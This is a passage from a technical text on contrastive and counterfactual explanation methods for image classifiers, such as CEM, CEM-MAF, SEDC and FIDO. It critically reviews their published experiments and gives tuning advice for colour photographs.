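For the digit experiment, Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 60,000 MNIST images, and it classified about 99.4% of the test images correctly. They ran CEM on its decisions with and without an autoencoder that compressed each 28 × 28 image to a 14 × 14 grid. With the autoencoder, the remaining outline of a 5 was more pronounced, and the loop that turned a 1 into a 6 was thicker. When CEM turned a 0 into an 8, using the autoencoder made it add pixels to the bottom loop, which brought the two holes closer in size. These comparisons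 are judgements by eye on displayed examples, so they support the claim that the autoencoder makes the pictures easier to read, but not that it makes them more faithful to the network.

Human judges assessed CEM's explanations for the company invoices. A network with 91.6% accuracy sorted the invoices by risk, using a few dozen facts about each vendor and purchase. Adding a feature has a clear meaning here because each feature is an event that either happened or did not. One high-risk invoice involved unusually high spending with one vendor, a risky type of commodity, a vendor with a low financial-maturity rating, and an address that was only a post-office box. CEM left the maturity rating out of the pertinent positive, so the other three events were enough for the high-risk label. The pertinent negatives were registrations with the company and with a business directory, both of which the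 vendor lacked. An expert agreed that those registrations would have lowered the risk.

Experts reviewed 45 invoices, 15 from each risk level, and said whether the highlighted features suited the classification. The results were as follows.

| Method | Agreement on present features | Agreement on absent features |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| LRP | 88.2% | not applicable |
| LIME | 86.6% | not applicable |

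CEM's lead over LRP is 2.1 percentage points, or about one invoice in 45, which is far too little to rank the methods. Neither of CEM's percentages corresponds to a whole number of invoices, so they presumably average the verdicts of several experts. The 94.7% for absent features is more interesting because neither of the other methods produces anything comparable. But the experts judged whether an explanation made sense to someone who knows invoices, so if a network reached the right label for a strange reason, an accurate explanation would score badly.

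The brain study used scans of 147 people with autism and 146 without. The data for each person were the correlations in activity between every pair of 200 brain regions while the person rested. A single-layer network correctly classified 61.17% of the people left out of its training, where guessing would get about half right. Dhurandhar and colleagues used CEM to explain its decisions for ten people, five of whom it had classified as autistic. In four of these five, the pertinent positives mostly involved the visual network. In all five, the pertinent negatives tended to involve the default mode network, a set of regions that is active at rest. The pattern was reversed for the five people classified as typical. LRP linked the visual network to only two of the five people classified as autistic, which Dhurandhar and colleagues took as evidence that CEM is more robust.

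That conclusion is too strong to draw from ten people and a classifier that is wrong in nearly four cases out of ten. The reversal is also less surprising because a single-layer network gives each connection one fixed weight for or against autism. When CEM explains an "autistic" label, it has to draw the pertinent negatives from connections whose weights favour "typical", and it draws the pertinent positives for "typical" from the same connections. The ten explanations mostly reflect one set of weights, so they aren't ten independent findings. The match with earlier research on autism is an encouraging sign about what the network learned, but it is weak evidence about CEM.

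### What the 100% figure measures

Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested CEM without human judges. They gave the classifier each pertinent positive by itself and each original image with its pertinent negative added. On all three datasets, every pertinent positive kept the label and every pertinent negative changed it. They concluded from this that people can trust the method to produce highly informative explanations.

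The figure follows from how the search stores its results. Seldon's code extends Dhurandhar and colleagues' released code and checks the current candidate's label after every round. It stores the candidate only if the label condition holds and the elastic-net penalty is lower than that of the best one so far. A successful search therefore can't return an invalid image, and the figure can fall below 100% only if the search finds no valid candidate for some input.

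The figure therefore shows that the solver succeeded on every tested input. This is useful to know because a search with badly chosen settings can fail to find a solution. Of the four criteria for counterfactuals, though, the figure covers only validity. An attack that stored its results in the same way would also score 100%, even if its changes were meaningless speckle.

Allowing pixels only to brighten gives some protection against speckle, but less as images get larger. In the earlier linear example, every weight has size 0.01 and the score must change by 5. Suppose that half of the weights are positive and that every pixel has room to brighten. Only half of the pixel values can then raise the score by brightening, so each must change twice as much. In a digit image, the required change rises from 0.64 to 1.28, which is more than the whole range from black to white, so no such perturbation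 exists. In a colour photograph, it rises from 0.0033 to 0.0066, which is less than two grey levels and still invisible.

A valid result may also depend heavily on the settings. The Alan Turing Institute warns in its catalogue entry *Contrastive Explanation Method* that CEM can be highly sensitive to its settings and may produce unrealistic examples. Seldon advises users to test how robust the default values are on their own data. If a small change in $\beta$ or $\gamma$ moves the pertinent negative to another part of the image, both results would still count towards the 100%.

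### Exact answers for simple models

Artelt and Hammer object that CEM offers no theoretical guarantees. With a deep network, the objective has many local minima, and the solver may stop at one far above the lowest. For several simpler kinds of classifier, they replace the weighted hinge loss with a strict condition that the pertinent positive must keep the label, and minimize its L1 norm under that condition. This removes $c$, $\kappa$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. For a linear classifier, the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Quadratic classifiers generally need an approximate solver. For classifiers that label an input by its nearest stored prototype, the method solves one problem for each prototype of the right class and keeps the best answer. A second stage then moves the remaining features as close to their original values as possible without changing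 the label.

If the surviving features must keep their exact original values, the smallest sufficient set for a linear classifier can be found by sorting the features by their contributions and adding them from the largest down until the label is kept. Suppose that a positive score keeps the label, the constant term is −1, and four features contribute 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. The largest contribution alone gives a score of −0.2, which is too low. Adding the second largest raises the score to 0.3, so those two features are the smallest sufficient set.

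Artelt and Hammer tested their method on four tables of measurements, after rescaling each feature so that zero was its average. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the pertinent positive was always a single feature, even on the breast-cancer data, which has 30 features. The sorted-list method, which is exact, kept just as few. On small images of digits, the sparsest pertinent positives had very few pixels or none, and looked nothing like digits. Requiring the results to resemble the training data made them recognisable.

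These answers look meaningless, perhaps because a minimal sufficient part of an image contains too little for a person to interpret. A poor search can't be the reason, since the answers are minimal.

### When most of the image is blank

The pertinent positive can be empty because a classifier must give every input a label, including a blank one. If a digit network labels an all-black image "1", then the pertinent positive for a "1" needs no ink. Artelt and Hammer suggest reporting only the pertinent negative in such cases, or forcing some features to stay. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes a related difficulty with scans. Masking parts of a scan can show where a classifier located a tumour, but there is no location to show when the classifier found no tumour, so the paper uses counterfactual images for such scans.

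Even when something remains, the image that the network labels is unlike anything in its training set. Seldon's *Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) applied to MNIST* gives an extreme example. Its network, which has 98.7% accuracy, labels a digit "5" with a probability of 0.9996. CEM finds an addition that makes the digit a 3 and a remainder, the pertinent positive, that is still a 5. The pixel values run from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white. To test the pertinent positive, the code subtracts a darkened copy from the original. Wherever the two agree, the result is 0, which is mid-grey on this scale. Where the copy has darkened a white stroke to black, the result is 1.0, which is brighter than any white in the training images. The network is therefore labelling over-bright strokes on grey, although it learned from white strokes on black. Scaling the images from 0 to 1 before training avoids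 this, because black is then 0.

Image classifiers can still label a photograph correctly after most of its pixels are removed, even when people can't reliably recognize what is left. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept the 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 photograph that best preserved a network's decision and blanked the rest. One network correctly classified 92.5% of the full test photographs and 92.5% of the reduced ones. Four people classified reduced versions of 100 photographs with an average accuracy of 19.2%, compared with 10% for guessing.

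Carter and colleagues argue that the remnants hold real statistical patterns and are not just a quirk of the network. They trained new networks only on the remnants, and these also reached 92.5% accuracy on the remnants of test images. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the original network's decisions determined which pixels stayed, even in the test images, so the positions of those pixels may reveal how it classified each image. New networks that learned to use those positions would match the original's accuracy. The remnants also transferred poorly between networks trained on full photographs. One network classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design reached only 25.8% on them.

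Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, covered parts of images to find minimal sets of pixels sufficient for 15 ImageNet classifiers. On average, the classifiers needed between 5% and 25% of the image. They accept that virtually every covered image is unlike the training data, but regard sensible labels on such images as a sign that the networks can handle them. They also report that the pixels their method finds nearly always lie on the object or overlap it. Carter and colleagues applied a different search to Inception v3, also among the 15 designs, and found sufficient pixels concentrated near the borders, such as those tracing the plate and table in an image of a pizza. Kelly and colleagues found that misclassified images had larger sufficient sets, while Carter and colleagues found that they had smaller ones, so the size of a pertinent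 positive is a poor guide to whether the label is right.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) kept selected pixels in ten photographs and measured the probability of the class they were meant to support. The average probability was 0.68 when grey filled the rest and 0.93 when a blurred copy of the photograph did. For a spaniel, it rose from 0.34 to 0.93. This shows that "enough" has no fixed meaning unless the fill is stated. It does not show that blur is the fairer test, because the blurred copy still contains information about the photograph.

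A pertinent positive shows only that a given network keeps its label when the selected pixels stay and all others are set to a chosen blank value. This does not mean that the network relied on the selected pixels in the full image, where others might also have been enough. With $\kappa=0$, the network may also keep the label by only a tiny margin. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) sets a stricter standard, which also requires the remaining pixels to keep a stated fraction of the network's original confidence.

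## Tuning the method when the input is a colour photograph

CEM needs little tuning on handwritten digits, but most of the settings that work for digits cause problems on a colour photograph, beginning with the no-information value. This value determines both what a pertinent positive leaves blank and which changes count as additions when CEM searches for a pertinent negative.

### No colour means "nothing there"

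In a digit image, brightening a black pixel adds ink. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations*, point out that this rule does not hold in photographs, where the background can be any colour. Suppose a photograph shows a black cat in front of a pale wall. If brightening counts as adding, the search may brighten the cat until it matches the wall. The label then changes, and CEM reports that the original photograph lacked something, even though the search removed the cat.

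Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested using the most prominent pixel value in a colour image, such as the median or mode, as the blank value. Seldon's code can compute a median or mean for each pixel position from the training images, although Seldon's guide calls this naive and recommends relying on knowledge of the subject. The code counts a change as an addition if it moves a value further from the blank value. If the blank value is mid-grey (0.5), brightening a cat pixel from 0.1 to 0.8 doesn't count, because 0.8 is closer to mid-grey than 0.1 is. This rule blocks most changes that would erase the cat, though a jump to 0.95 would still count as an addition. With mid-grey as the blank value, the method also treats a grey elephant as blank and a white sky as content, and most of the permitted additions just increase contrast.

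If no pixel value clearly means "nothing there", it is better to drop the restriction to additions. The result is then an ordinary counterfactual image, and it shouldn't be presented as evidence that anything was absent from the original.

### Penalties that grow with the picture

CEM's size penalties add up the changes to all the values in an image. With $\beta=0.1$, changing every value by 0.01 gives an L1 term of 0.78 for a digit with 784 values and 150.5 for a photograph with 150,528. The squared L2 term rises from 0.08 to 15.1.

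The class loss doesn't grow in this way, because it only compares two class scores. In Seldon's version the scores are probabilities, so with $\kappa=0$ the loss can't exceed 1 before the code multiplies it by $c$. If $c$ is 10, flipping the label reduces the total loss by at most 10, while the change of 0.01 adds about 166. Even the invisible change of 0.0033 from the earlier linear example would add about 51, so the total loss is lowest when the photograph is left unchanged.

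The penalty for readable changes also grows. A fully white bar of 15 pixels on a digit has a penalty of 16.5. If we enlarge the digit to 224 × 224 pixels and copy it into three colour channels, the same bar covers 2,880 values and its penalty rises to 3,168, although it looks no different.

CEM's automatic search for $c$ can compensate by giving the class loss more weight, but it doesn't restore the balance between the two size penalties. If $\beta$ stays at 0.1, changing one value by $d$ adds $0.1d$ to the L1 penalty and $d^2$ to the squared L2 penalty. The L2 penalty is therefore about ten times larger for new ink on a digit, where $d$ is near 1, while the L1 penalty is ten times larger for a change of 0.01 in a photograph.

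### Nothing moves, then everything does

With the usual settings, Seldon's code changes a pixel only if that pixel's own gradient exceeds 10. The class score depends on many more values in a photograph than in an image of a digit, so each value usually has a smaller gradient.

For the linear photograph classifier with weights of size 0.00072, a class loss that uses logits has gradients of size $0.00072\,c$. With a step size of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.1, no pixel changes until $c$ passes about 13,900. Starting from 10, the search tries 100, 1,000 and 10,000 without changing any pixels. At 100,000 the gradients reach 72, so each step is 0.72, or 0.62 after subtracting the threshold. In one round, about half the colour values in the photograph, those that raise the rival score when brightened, increase by up to 0.62 of the full range.

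The code then tries smaller values of $c$ between the last failure and the last success. In the ninth run, at 15,625, the changes finally grow gradually, by about 0.01 in the first round. In the tenth, at about 12,800, the pixels again stay unchanged. Gradients in a real network are uneven, so a few influential pixels pass the threshold first and appear as isolated dots. Many others can follow when $c$ rises tenfold.

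Using probabilities instead of logits makes this worse. When a classifier assigns a probability of 0.9996 to its top class and nearly all the rest to one other class, the gradient of the probability gap is only about 0.0008 times that of the logit gap. The probability gradient grows about 600-fold as the two classes approach a tie. The code caps each gradient at 100 by default, and all the pixels that reach the cap move by the same amount, however much they matter. Dhurandhar and colleagues avoided this problem by using logits for their digit network.

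### A poor autoencoder rewards blur

Dhurandhar and colleagues include the realism term only when they have an accurate autoencoder. This requirement is easy to meet for digits. The autoencoder in Seldon's digit example has 5,250 parameters and compresses 784 values to 196. With only the number of colour channels changed, the same design would compress a photograph's 150,528 values to 12,544, or one number for each block of four colour pixels. The reconstruction would lose most of the colour and much of the fine texture.

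Suppose such an autoencoder rebuilds an unaltered photograph with a typical error of 0.05 per value. With $\gamma=100$, the realism term starts at 37,632. Smoothing the photograph enough to lower this term by 1% reduces it by 376, more than twice the penalty for changing every value by 0.01. The search will therefore blur the picture whether or not that helps to change the label. Even if it may only brighten pixels, it can still smooth the picture by filling in thin dark lines.

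Before using an autoencoder, a developer should check how it reconstructs some unaltered photographs. If it blurs fur and grass, the realism term will push counterfactual images towards blur as well. Penalising only the increase over the original photograph's reconstruction error lowers the term's starting value, but the term still rewards blur.

### Searching without gradients

Some classifiers return class probabilities but give no access to their weights. The search then has to estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time and measuring how the output changes. For a photograph, this takes 150,528 predictions per step, plus one for the unchanged image. At 1,000 predictions a second, a run of 1,000 steps takes about 42 hours, and ten runs take more than 17 days.

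Seldon's code needs four times as many predictions because it raises and lowers each value in two versions of the image. It also builds a square table with a row and a column for every input value, and for a photograph this table would take up 181 gigabytes of memory.

Seldon's *Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) applied to Iris dataset* uses CEM on flowers described by four measurements, and warns that the method can take a lot of computation with a photograph classifier. It recommends processing several steps in one batch to reduce the number of prediction calls. But in the code, each batch still contains every altered image from every step, so the classifier has just as many images to label. Luss and colleagues leave explanations for classifiers that can only be queried to future work. For now, without access to the classifier's gradients, pixel-by-pixel CEM is impractical on photographs.

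### A tuning routine

Several defaults in *alibi.explainers.cem*, Seldon's reference page for the Alibi software library, differ from the settings in its digit example.

| Setting | Digit example | Library default |
|---|---|---|
| No-information value | −1 | none |
| Permitted pixel range | −0.5 to 0.5 | ±10 billion |
| Margin $\kappa$ | 0 | 0 |
| L1 weight $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Realism weight $\gamma$ | 100 | 0 |
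| Starting value of $c$ | 1 | 10 |
| Values of $c$ tried | 10 | 10 |
| Rounds for each $c$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Initial step size | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cap on gradients | ±1,000 | ±100 |

The default settings include no realism term and effectively no limit on pixel values. The routine below is one way to follow Seldon's advice and test the settings on photographs.

The first step is to average each penalty over the number of values instead of summing it, so that a change of 0.01 everywhere gets the same penalty at any image size. Multiplying the averages by 784 keeps the balance that worked for digits. For a photograph, this means a $\beta$ of about 0.0005 and a $\gamma$ of about 0.5, with the squared L2 term scaled down in the same proportion. Seldon's code has no option for scaling the L2 term, so the user has to edit the loss.

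The next step is to normalise the gradient by dividing it by its root mean square. The step size then directly sets how far a typical value moves, so a step size of 0.002 moves it by half a grey level. Normalising the combined gradient of the class loss and the penalties is best, since normalising each one separately would change their relative weights from round to round. The soft threshold should shrink in proportion to the actual step, as it does in standard FISTA. Some diffusion methods, covered later, also normalise gradients.

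It also helps to log each term separately, because certain patterns in the values point to particular faults. Seldon's code has an option that prints the terms ten times per run. The printed class loss and autoencoder term already include their weights, but the L1 figure still has to be multiplied by $\beta$.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| L1 stays at exactly 0 | No pixel passes the soft threshold |
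| L1 jumps from 0 to thousands | $c$ or the step size is too large |
| The largest gradient stays at the cap | The cap is setting the size of the changes |
| The autoencoder term is the largest from the start | The autoencoder rebuilds the original badly |

With the logging in place, the first step is to sweep $c$ with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ at zero. Doubling $c$ each time is safer than multiplying it by ten. If the label never flips without these penalties, the problem is probably the step size or the gradients, and adjusting $\beta$ won't help. Once most labels flip, the next step is to raise $\beta$ until the changes cover fewer pixels, and the last is to add the autoencoder.

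It is best to choose the settings on one set of photographs and report results on another, including every photograph for which the search found nothing. Luss and colleagues also recommend tuning once on a validation set and using the same settings for all later explanations. Picking the best-looking result for each photograph would hide how often the method fails. It is also worth halving and doubling each weight to see whether the change stays in the same part of the picture.

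This routine makes the search work as intended, but it can't make the result readable. Better tuning only brings the search closer to the smallest change that flips the label, and that change is usually invisible.

CEM can also struggle with small greyscale images. Luss and colleagues ran it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes at the same 28 × 28 size as the digits. It usually changed the label by altering a few pixels, which left the picture looking almost the same. For one picture of trousers, it found no reasonably sparse answer. They think CEM does better on digits because digits have more structure.

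### Adding attributes instead of brightness

Luss and colleagues' alternative is CEM-MAF, the Contrastive Explanations Method using Monotonic Attribute Functions, which defines an addition in terms of attributes that people can name, such as bangs or heavy makeup. An attribute function $g_i$ scores how strongly attribute $i$ is present in an image, and an addition raises one or more of these scores without lowering any. They published the final version at KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2021.

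CEM-MAF doesn't edit pixels directly to find a pertinent negative. It uses a generator $G$ that builds an image from a latent code $z$, a much shorter list of numbers, and searches for a code that solves

$$\min_{z}\ \gamma\sum_i\max\{g_i(x)-g_i(x'),0\}+\beta\sum_i|g_i(x')|+c\,f_{\text{neg}}+\eta\|x-x'\|_2^2+\nu\|z_x-z\|_2^2$$

where $x'=G(z)$ is the new image and $z_x$ is the code that reproduces the original. The first term penalises any attribute that becomes weaker. The second is meant to keep the number of added attributes small. $f_{\text{neg}}$ is the hinge loss from CEM, and the last two terms keep the new image and its code close to the originals. Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ weight the attribute terms, not the autoencoder error and pixel changes that they weight in CEM.

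For photographs of celebrities' faces, Luss and colleagues used a GAN as the generator and trained a small network for each of eleven attributes. The classifier they explained had eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not. They left those three properties out of the attribute list because explaining a class by the properties that define it would be circular. For photographs of skin lesions, they had no attribute labels, so they trained an autoencoder whose code tends to represent different properties in separate dimensions. They picked ten of those dimensions, corresponding to size, roundness, darkness and border definition.

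This method also needs tuning. The experiments used 100 for $\gamma$, after trials of 1 and 100. For $\beta$, six values were tried, and the final choices were 100 for faces, 1 for lesions and 0.01 for clothes. Both $\eta$ and $\nu$ stayed at 1. The search for $c$ has nine rounds of 1,000 steps, so finding one pertinent negative takes up to 9,000 steps. On faces, each step involves the generator, the classifier and all eleven attribute networks.

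IBM's toolkit AIX360 includes a shorter worked example, with a single run of 250 steps. The classifier labels a face as an old man who isn't smiling. CEM-MAF produces a smiling version with the explanation "Added High_Cheekbones". The scaling problem is still visible in the log, where the image distance makes up 95% of the total loss in the first round and 79% in the last. In the rounds shown, the image distance ranges from about 1,100 to 7,000, while the weighted class loss never exceeds 88.

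For pertinent positives, CEM-MAF divides the original image into about 200 patches, ranks them and adds them one by one until the classifier gives the original label again. In the AIX360 example, the classifier labelled the man young after each of the first five patches and gave the original label, "old, male, not smiling", after the sixth.

### Results on faces and skin lesions

Some pertinent negatives agree with medical knowledge. Luss and colleagues show a melanoma that the classifier would have labelled an ordinary mole if it had been rounder, and melanomas do tend to be asymmetrical. In another example, darkening a benign growth changed its label to melanoma.

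They measured only the pertinent positives, comparing them with LIME and Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps from the gradients in a network's later layers.

| Images | Method | Patches kept | Label kept | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions | CEM-MAF | 25.8 | 100% | −0.73 |
| Lesions | LIME | 79.3 | 98.9% | −0.61 |
| Lesions | Grad-CAM | 174 | 97.4% | −0.42 |
| Faces | CEM-MAF | 11.1 | 100% | −0.57 |
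| Faces | LIME | 66.0 | 56.8% | −0.41 |
| Faces | Grad-CAM | 32.0 | 32.6% | 0.11 |

The order score measures whether the classifier grows more confident as patches go back in from most to least important, with −1 for a perfect order. CEM-MAF scores best on this measure for both kinds of image, which is the most informative result in the table. Its 100% follows from its stopping rule, which keeps adding patches until the label returns. LIME and Grad-CAM have no such rule, so a fairer comparison would have added their patches in ranked order until the label returned.

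An earlier version of the paper, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (2020), gave quite different figures, with LIME keeping the label on 30% of faces and Grad-CAM on 50% of lesions. All its percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests very small samples, whereas the final figures use at least 100 images per dataset. The earlier version also reports that a single patch was enough for the label "mole" because the data contained so many moles. Such a pertinent positive shows the classifier's default answer but very little about the lesion.

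### When an "addition" takes something away

One pertinent negative turned a woman's face into a man's by removing her bangs and changing her hair from black with brown highlights to a single colour. Luss and colleagues acknowledge that removing the bangs breaks the rule against deleting features, and explain that CEM-MAF penalises deletions but does not forbid them.

The settings for faces weaken even that penalty. Suppose that removing the bangs lowers their score from 0.9 to 0.1. With $\gamma=100$, the first term of the objective rises by 80. But the second term penalises every attribute present in the new image, including those in the original, so with $\beta=100$ it falls by 80. The two changes cancel, so the attribute terms add no net penalty for the deletion, whereas raising an attribute's score by the same amount adds 80. Making the second term penalise only increases in attribute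 scores would fix this, and the code could also reject any candidate that lowers an attribute's score by more than a small tolerance.

The lesion explanations fit the idea of an addition even less well. The change is "rounder" in some and "more oval" in another, and "lighter", "darker" or "smaller" in others. Several of the ten dimensions may affect the same property, but it is hard to see how two opposite changes could both be additions.

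The attribute networks also make mistakes. On 1,000 test faces, Luss and colleagues measured accuracies between 76.3% and 93.5% for ten of the eleven attributes, but only 63.7% for "oval face", where a coin toss would get 50%. Yet the final paper includes an explanation in which the classifier labels a woman young because she lacks an oval face. Luss and colleagues list robustness to such errors as future work.

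Even an accurate attribute network can give a misleading description. When CEM-MAF "added high cheekbones" to make one man smile, the generator also stretched his mouth into a closed-lipped smile. The classifier may have responded to the mouth, but "mouth" wasn't on the attribute list, so it couldn't appear in the explanation.

The settings can also change the foil. In the earlier version, Luss and colleagues removed the penalty on attributes for some faces by setting $\beta$ to 0. One young, smiling man then became an old, smiling woman, with brown hair, makeup and bangs added. With the penalty restored, the same photograph produced a young man who wasn't smiling, with only one attribute added. A reader who saw only one of these images would not know that the other setting produced a different foil.

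### What 200 people thought of the explanations

Luss and colleagues recruited 200 information technology workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge explanations of face classifications. Each participant completed 24 trials, with photographs drawn at random from a set of 76. In each trial, participants saw the classifier's label and one explanation, and rated the explanation's usefulness on a five-point scale. They then saw a second explanation from another method and rated how much it added to their understanding.

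In the first survey, 100 people compared CEM-MAF with LIME and Grad-CAM. CEM-MAF had a slight lead on both usefulness and added understanding. Its lead over Grad-CAM is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0018 for usefulness and 0.0006 for added understanding). Luss and colleagues call the lead over LIME highly significant too, but give no p-value. In the second survey, another 100 people rated the pertinent positives and negatives separately. The pertinent negatives accounted for most of the lead, while the pertinent positives did about as well as Grad-CAM.

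The pertinent negatives had an advantage in presentation, because they described the change in words, while the other explanations left people to interpret highlighted patches. Luss and colleagues think this directness made the pertinent negatives more useful. The study can't show how much of the benefit came from the contrast and how much from the caption. Adding captions to all the explanations would help separate the two.

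To make the comparison even, Luss and colleagues limited LIME to as many patches as the pertinent positive had. On faces, that averaged 11 patches instead of LIME's usual 66. They report that participants found explanations with few patches less useful, so the limit may have lowered LIME's ratings.

The ratings measure how well people felt they understood the classifier. Luss and colleagues considered asking participants to predict its labels, but expected that to favour methods that show more of the image. They also rejected a decision-making task, because people can recognise a smile without the classifier's help. These objections are reasonable for faces, but the ratings don't show whether participants who saw "added high cheekbones" could have predicted the classifier's label for the next photograph.

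## Changing or removing whole regions

CEM-MAF finds a pertinent positive by choosing among about 200 patches instead of 150,528 separate values. Other methods use regions to look for counterfactuals, and most need no generator. They differ mainly in what they replace a region with.

Searching over regions leaves far fewer combinations to test. There are about 568 trillion ways to choose three values from 150,528, and testing them all at 1,000 predictions a second would take about 18,000 years. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three regions from 200, which would take 22 minutes to test at the same rate. A greedy search, which keeps the best region and then looks for another to add, needs only 200 + 199 + 198 = 597 predictions.

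### Removing regions

*Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020) introduced SEDC (Search for EviDence Counterfactual). SEDC divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, then paints over each one in turn and checks the label. If no single removal changes the label, SEDC takes the superpixel whose removal lowered the class score most and removes it together with each of the others in turn. It keeps expanding whichever set has lowered the score most and has not yet been expanded, until the label changes.

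In one example, a network labelled a photograph of a dog as a chihuahua. Filling two of the photograph's 37 superpixels, both near the nose, with the photograph's average colour changed the label to French bulldog. Finding a pair takes at least 37 + 36 = 73 predictions, and finding a set of five would take at least 175.

A variant called SEDC-T lets the user choose the foil. Vermeire and Martens ran it on 2,121 misclassified photographs, with the correct class as the foil and a limit of 15 seconds per photograph. For 86% of them, it found superpixels whose removal produced the correct label. In a photograph of a beacon that a network had labelled "missile", SEDC-T selected clouds that resembled an exhaust plume. Many of the failures were photographs in which the wrong label was defensible, such as "desk" for a computer mouse on a desk. In one such photograph, removing everything but the mouse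 changed the label to "fly".

As with pertinent positives, the fill can affect the label, because no training photograph shows a mouse surrounded by flat colour. Vermeire and Martens note that a black fill has little effect on a mostly black picture, and they expect blur to work poorly when the label depends on shapes and edges. The search is therefore worth repeating with several fills. For the chihuahua, searches using random pixels or blur also identified the nose.

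Superpixel borders can also make the search miss a feature by cutting through it. Suppose that the label changes when the class score falls below 0.5, and that a border splits an eye in two. Removing either half lowers the score only from 1.0 to 0.9, because the network needs just one half, but removing both lowers it to 0.3. If removing an ear lowers the score to 0.8, the search starts with the ear. It may then add other regions that each lower the score a little until the label changes, without ever removing the whole eye. Checking whether removing fewer of these regions would also change the label can't fix this, because the eye isn't among them, but running the search with different segmentations might. Vermeire and Martens tried three segmentations on the chihuahua, and the search selected the nose each time.

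Some features, such as the overall tint of a photograph, don't belong to any one region. If a network recognises beaches by their warm tint, removing one superpixel hardly matters, so the search removes more and more of them, and one overall cause looks like many small ones. In a test on 100 photographs of cats, two explanations contained 16 and 23 superpixels. Large, scattered explanations like these don't prove that the network relies on overall colour or texture, but they are a good reason to change the tint of the whole photograph and check whether the label changes.

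### Swapping in a piece of the other class

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, replace parts of the original photograph with parts of a donor photograph that the network assigns to the foil class. They make the swap inside the network. The early layers of VGG-16, a widely used photograph classifier, turn an image into a 7 × 7 grid of cells, each with 512 numbers that describe one part of the image. The later layers turn this grid into class scores. If $F$ is the grid for the original and $F'$ the grid for the donor, the edited grid is

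$$F^*=(\mathbf{1}-a)\circ F+a\circ PF'$$

Here $P$ rearranges the donor's cells, $a$ is a list of 49 zeros and ones where 1 marks a cell to replace, and $\circ$ multiplies each cell by its entry in the list.

In each round, the search tries every donor cell in every position, which takes up to 49 × 49 = 2,401 predictions. Only the later layers have to run for each prediction. The search keeps the swap that raises the foil's score most and repeats until the label changes. On photographs of 200 bird species, this took 5.3 swaps on average when the foil was a similar species and 7.4 when it was a random one.

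The classifier gives the new label to the edited grid, and there may be no image that would produce that grid. Goyal and colleagues also paste the corresponding pixel patches together, but only to illustrate the swap. The classifier may not give this composite the foil's label, so that needs to be checked before the composite is used as a counterfactual image.

The composites also have visible faults. In one, the donor bird's long legs replace the original bird's head. In another, the change to the neck's colour makes sense, but the pieces don't line up because the birds' poses differ. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) say that methods of this kind often fail to converge and often produce images that people find hard to interpret.

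Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, made two changes to reduce such mismatches. They used another network, trained without labels, to estimate whether two cells show the same body part, and favoured swaps between matching parts. They also let the search use several donor photographs. This slowed the search, so they kept only the most similar 10% of cell pairs before running the classifier. The table gives their results for VGG-16 on the bird photographs.

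| Version | Swaps between the same part | Swaps needed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With part matching | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several donors | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, after discarding pairs | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

Part matching alone makes the swaps more realistic but requires more of them, which takes the result further from the starting image. Extra donors reduce the number of swaps because the search has more to choose from. Even in the full version, nearly two thirds of the swaps fail the test for matching parts. The paper describes the method as about ten times faster than the original method, but this is only true if the original also searches several donors. With one donor, the original is slightly faster.

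Vandenhende and colleagues argue that their explanations stay faithful because the extra network does not change the class scores, but it still influences which swaps the reader sees. If a classifier responds to legs where a head should be, a method that favours matching parts is less likely to reveal it.

### Filling the gap with a generator

Filling a removed region with natural-looking content avoids showing the classifier a blank or blurred patch. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) removes part of a photograph and uses a generator to complete it from what is left. The method, FIDO, gives each pixel a probability of removal, starting at 0.5. At each step it samples several sets of pixels to remove, fills the gaps, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. A penalty keeps the selected region small. To discourage isolated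 dots, FIDO adjusts a 56 × 56 grid of probabilities and enlarges it to the size of the photograph. One image takes about a minute on a graphics processor.

FIDO can search for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the class score, or for the smallest region that preserves the score when the generator redraws everything else. The first search produced more artefacts. Chang and colleagues suspect that lowering the score is too easy, because raising the probability of any of the 999 other classes is enough, and adversarial examples exploit the same freedom. They used the second search in their remaining experiments, so most of their results are closer to pertinent positives than to counterfactuals.

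They compared a GAN trained to complete photographs with simpler fills. One measure gives lower, better scores to small regions that the classifier still labels confidently after cropping. The GAN scored −0.02, blur 0.77 and the average colour 0.84. But the GAN did worse than blur at outlining the whole object, with an error rate of 57.0% against 51.6%. They didn't expect a close match with hand-drawn outlines, because a classifier may need only part of an object or may use its surroundings. For a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO selected part of the net around it, which suggests that the classifier may be relying on a shortcut.

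A good generator can also hide what the classifier uses. If FIDO removes one wing of a bird, the generator may draw another, leaving the label unchanged even if the classifier relies on wings. The test therefore measures what a region adds to the information in the rest of the photograph. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the generator limits the method. Newer diffusion methods can also restrict their changes to a region, but they use the classifier to guide what appears there.

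### Borrowing pixel values from causal explanations

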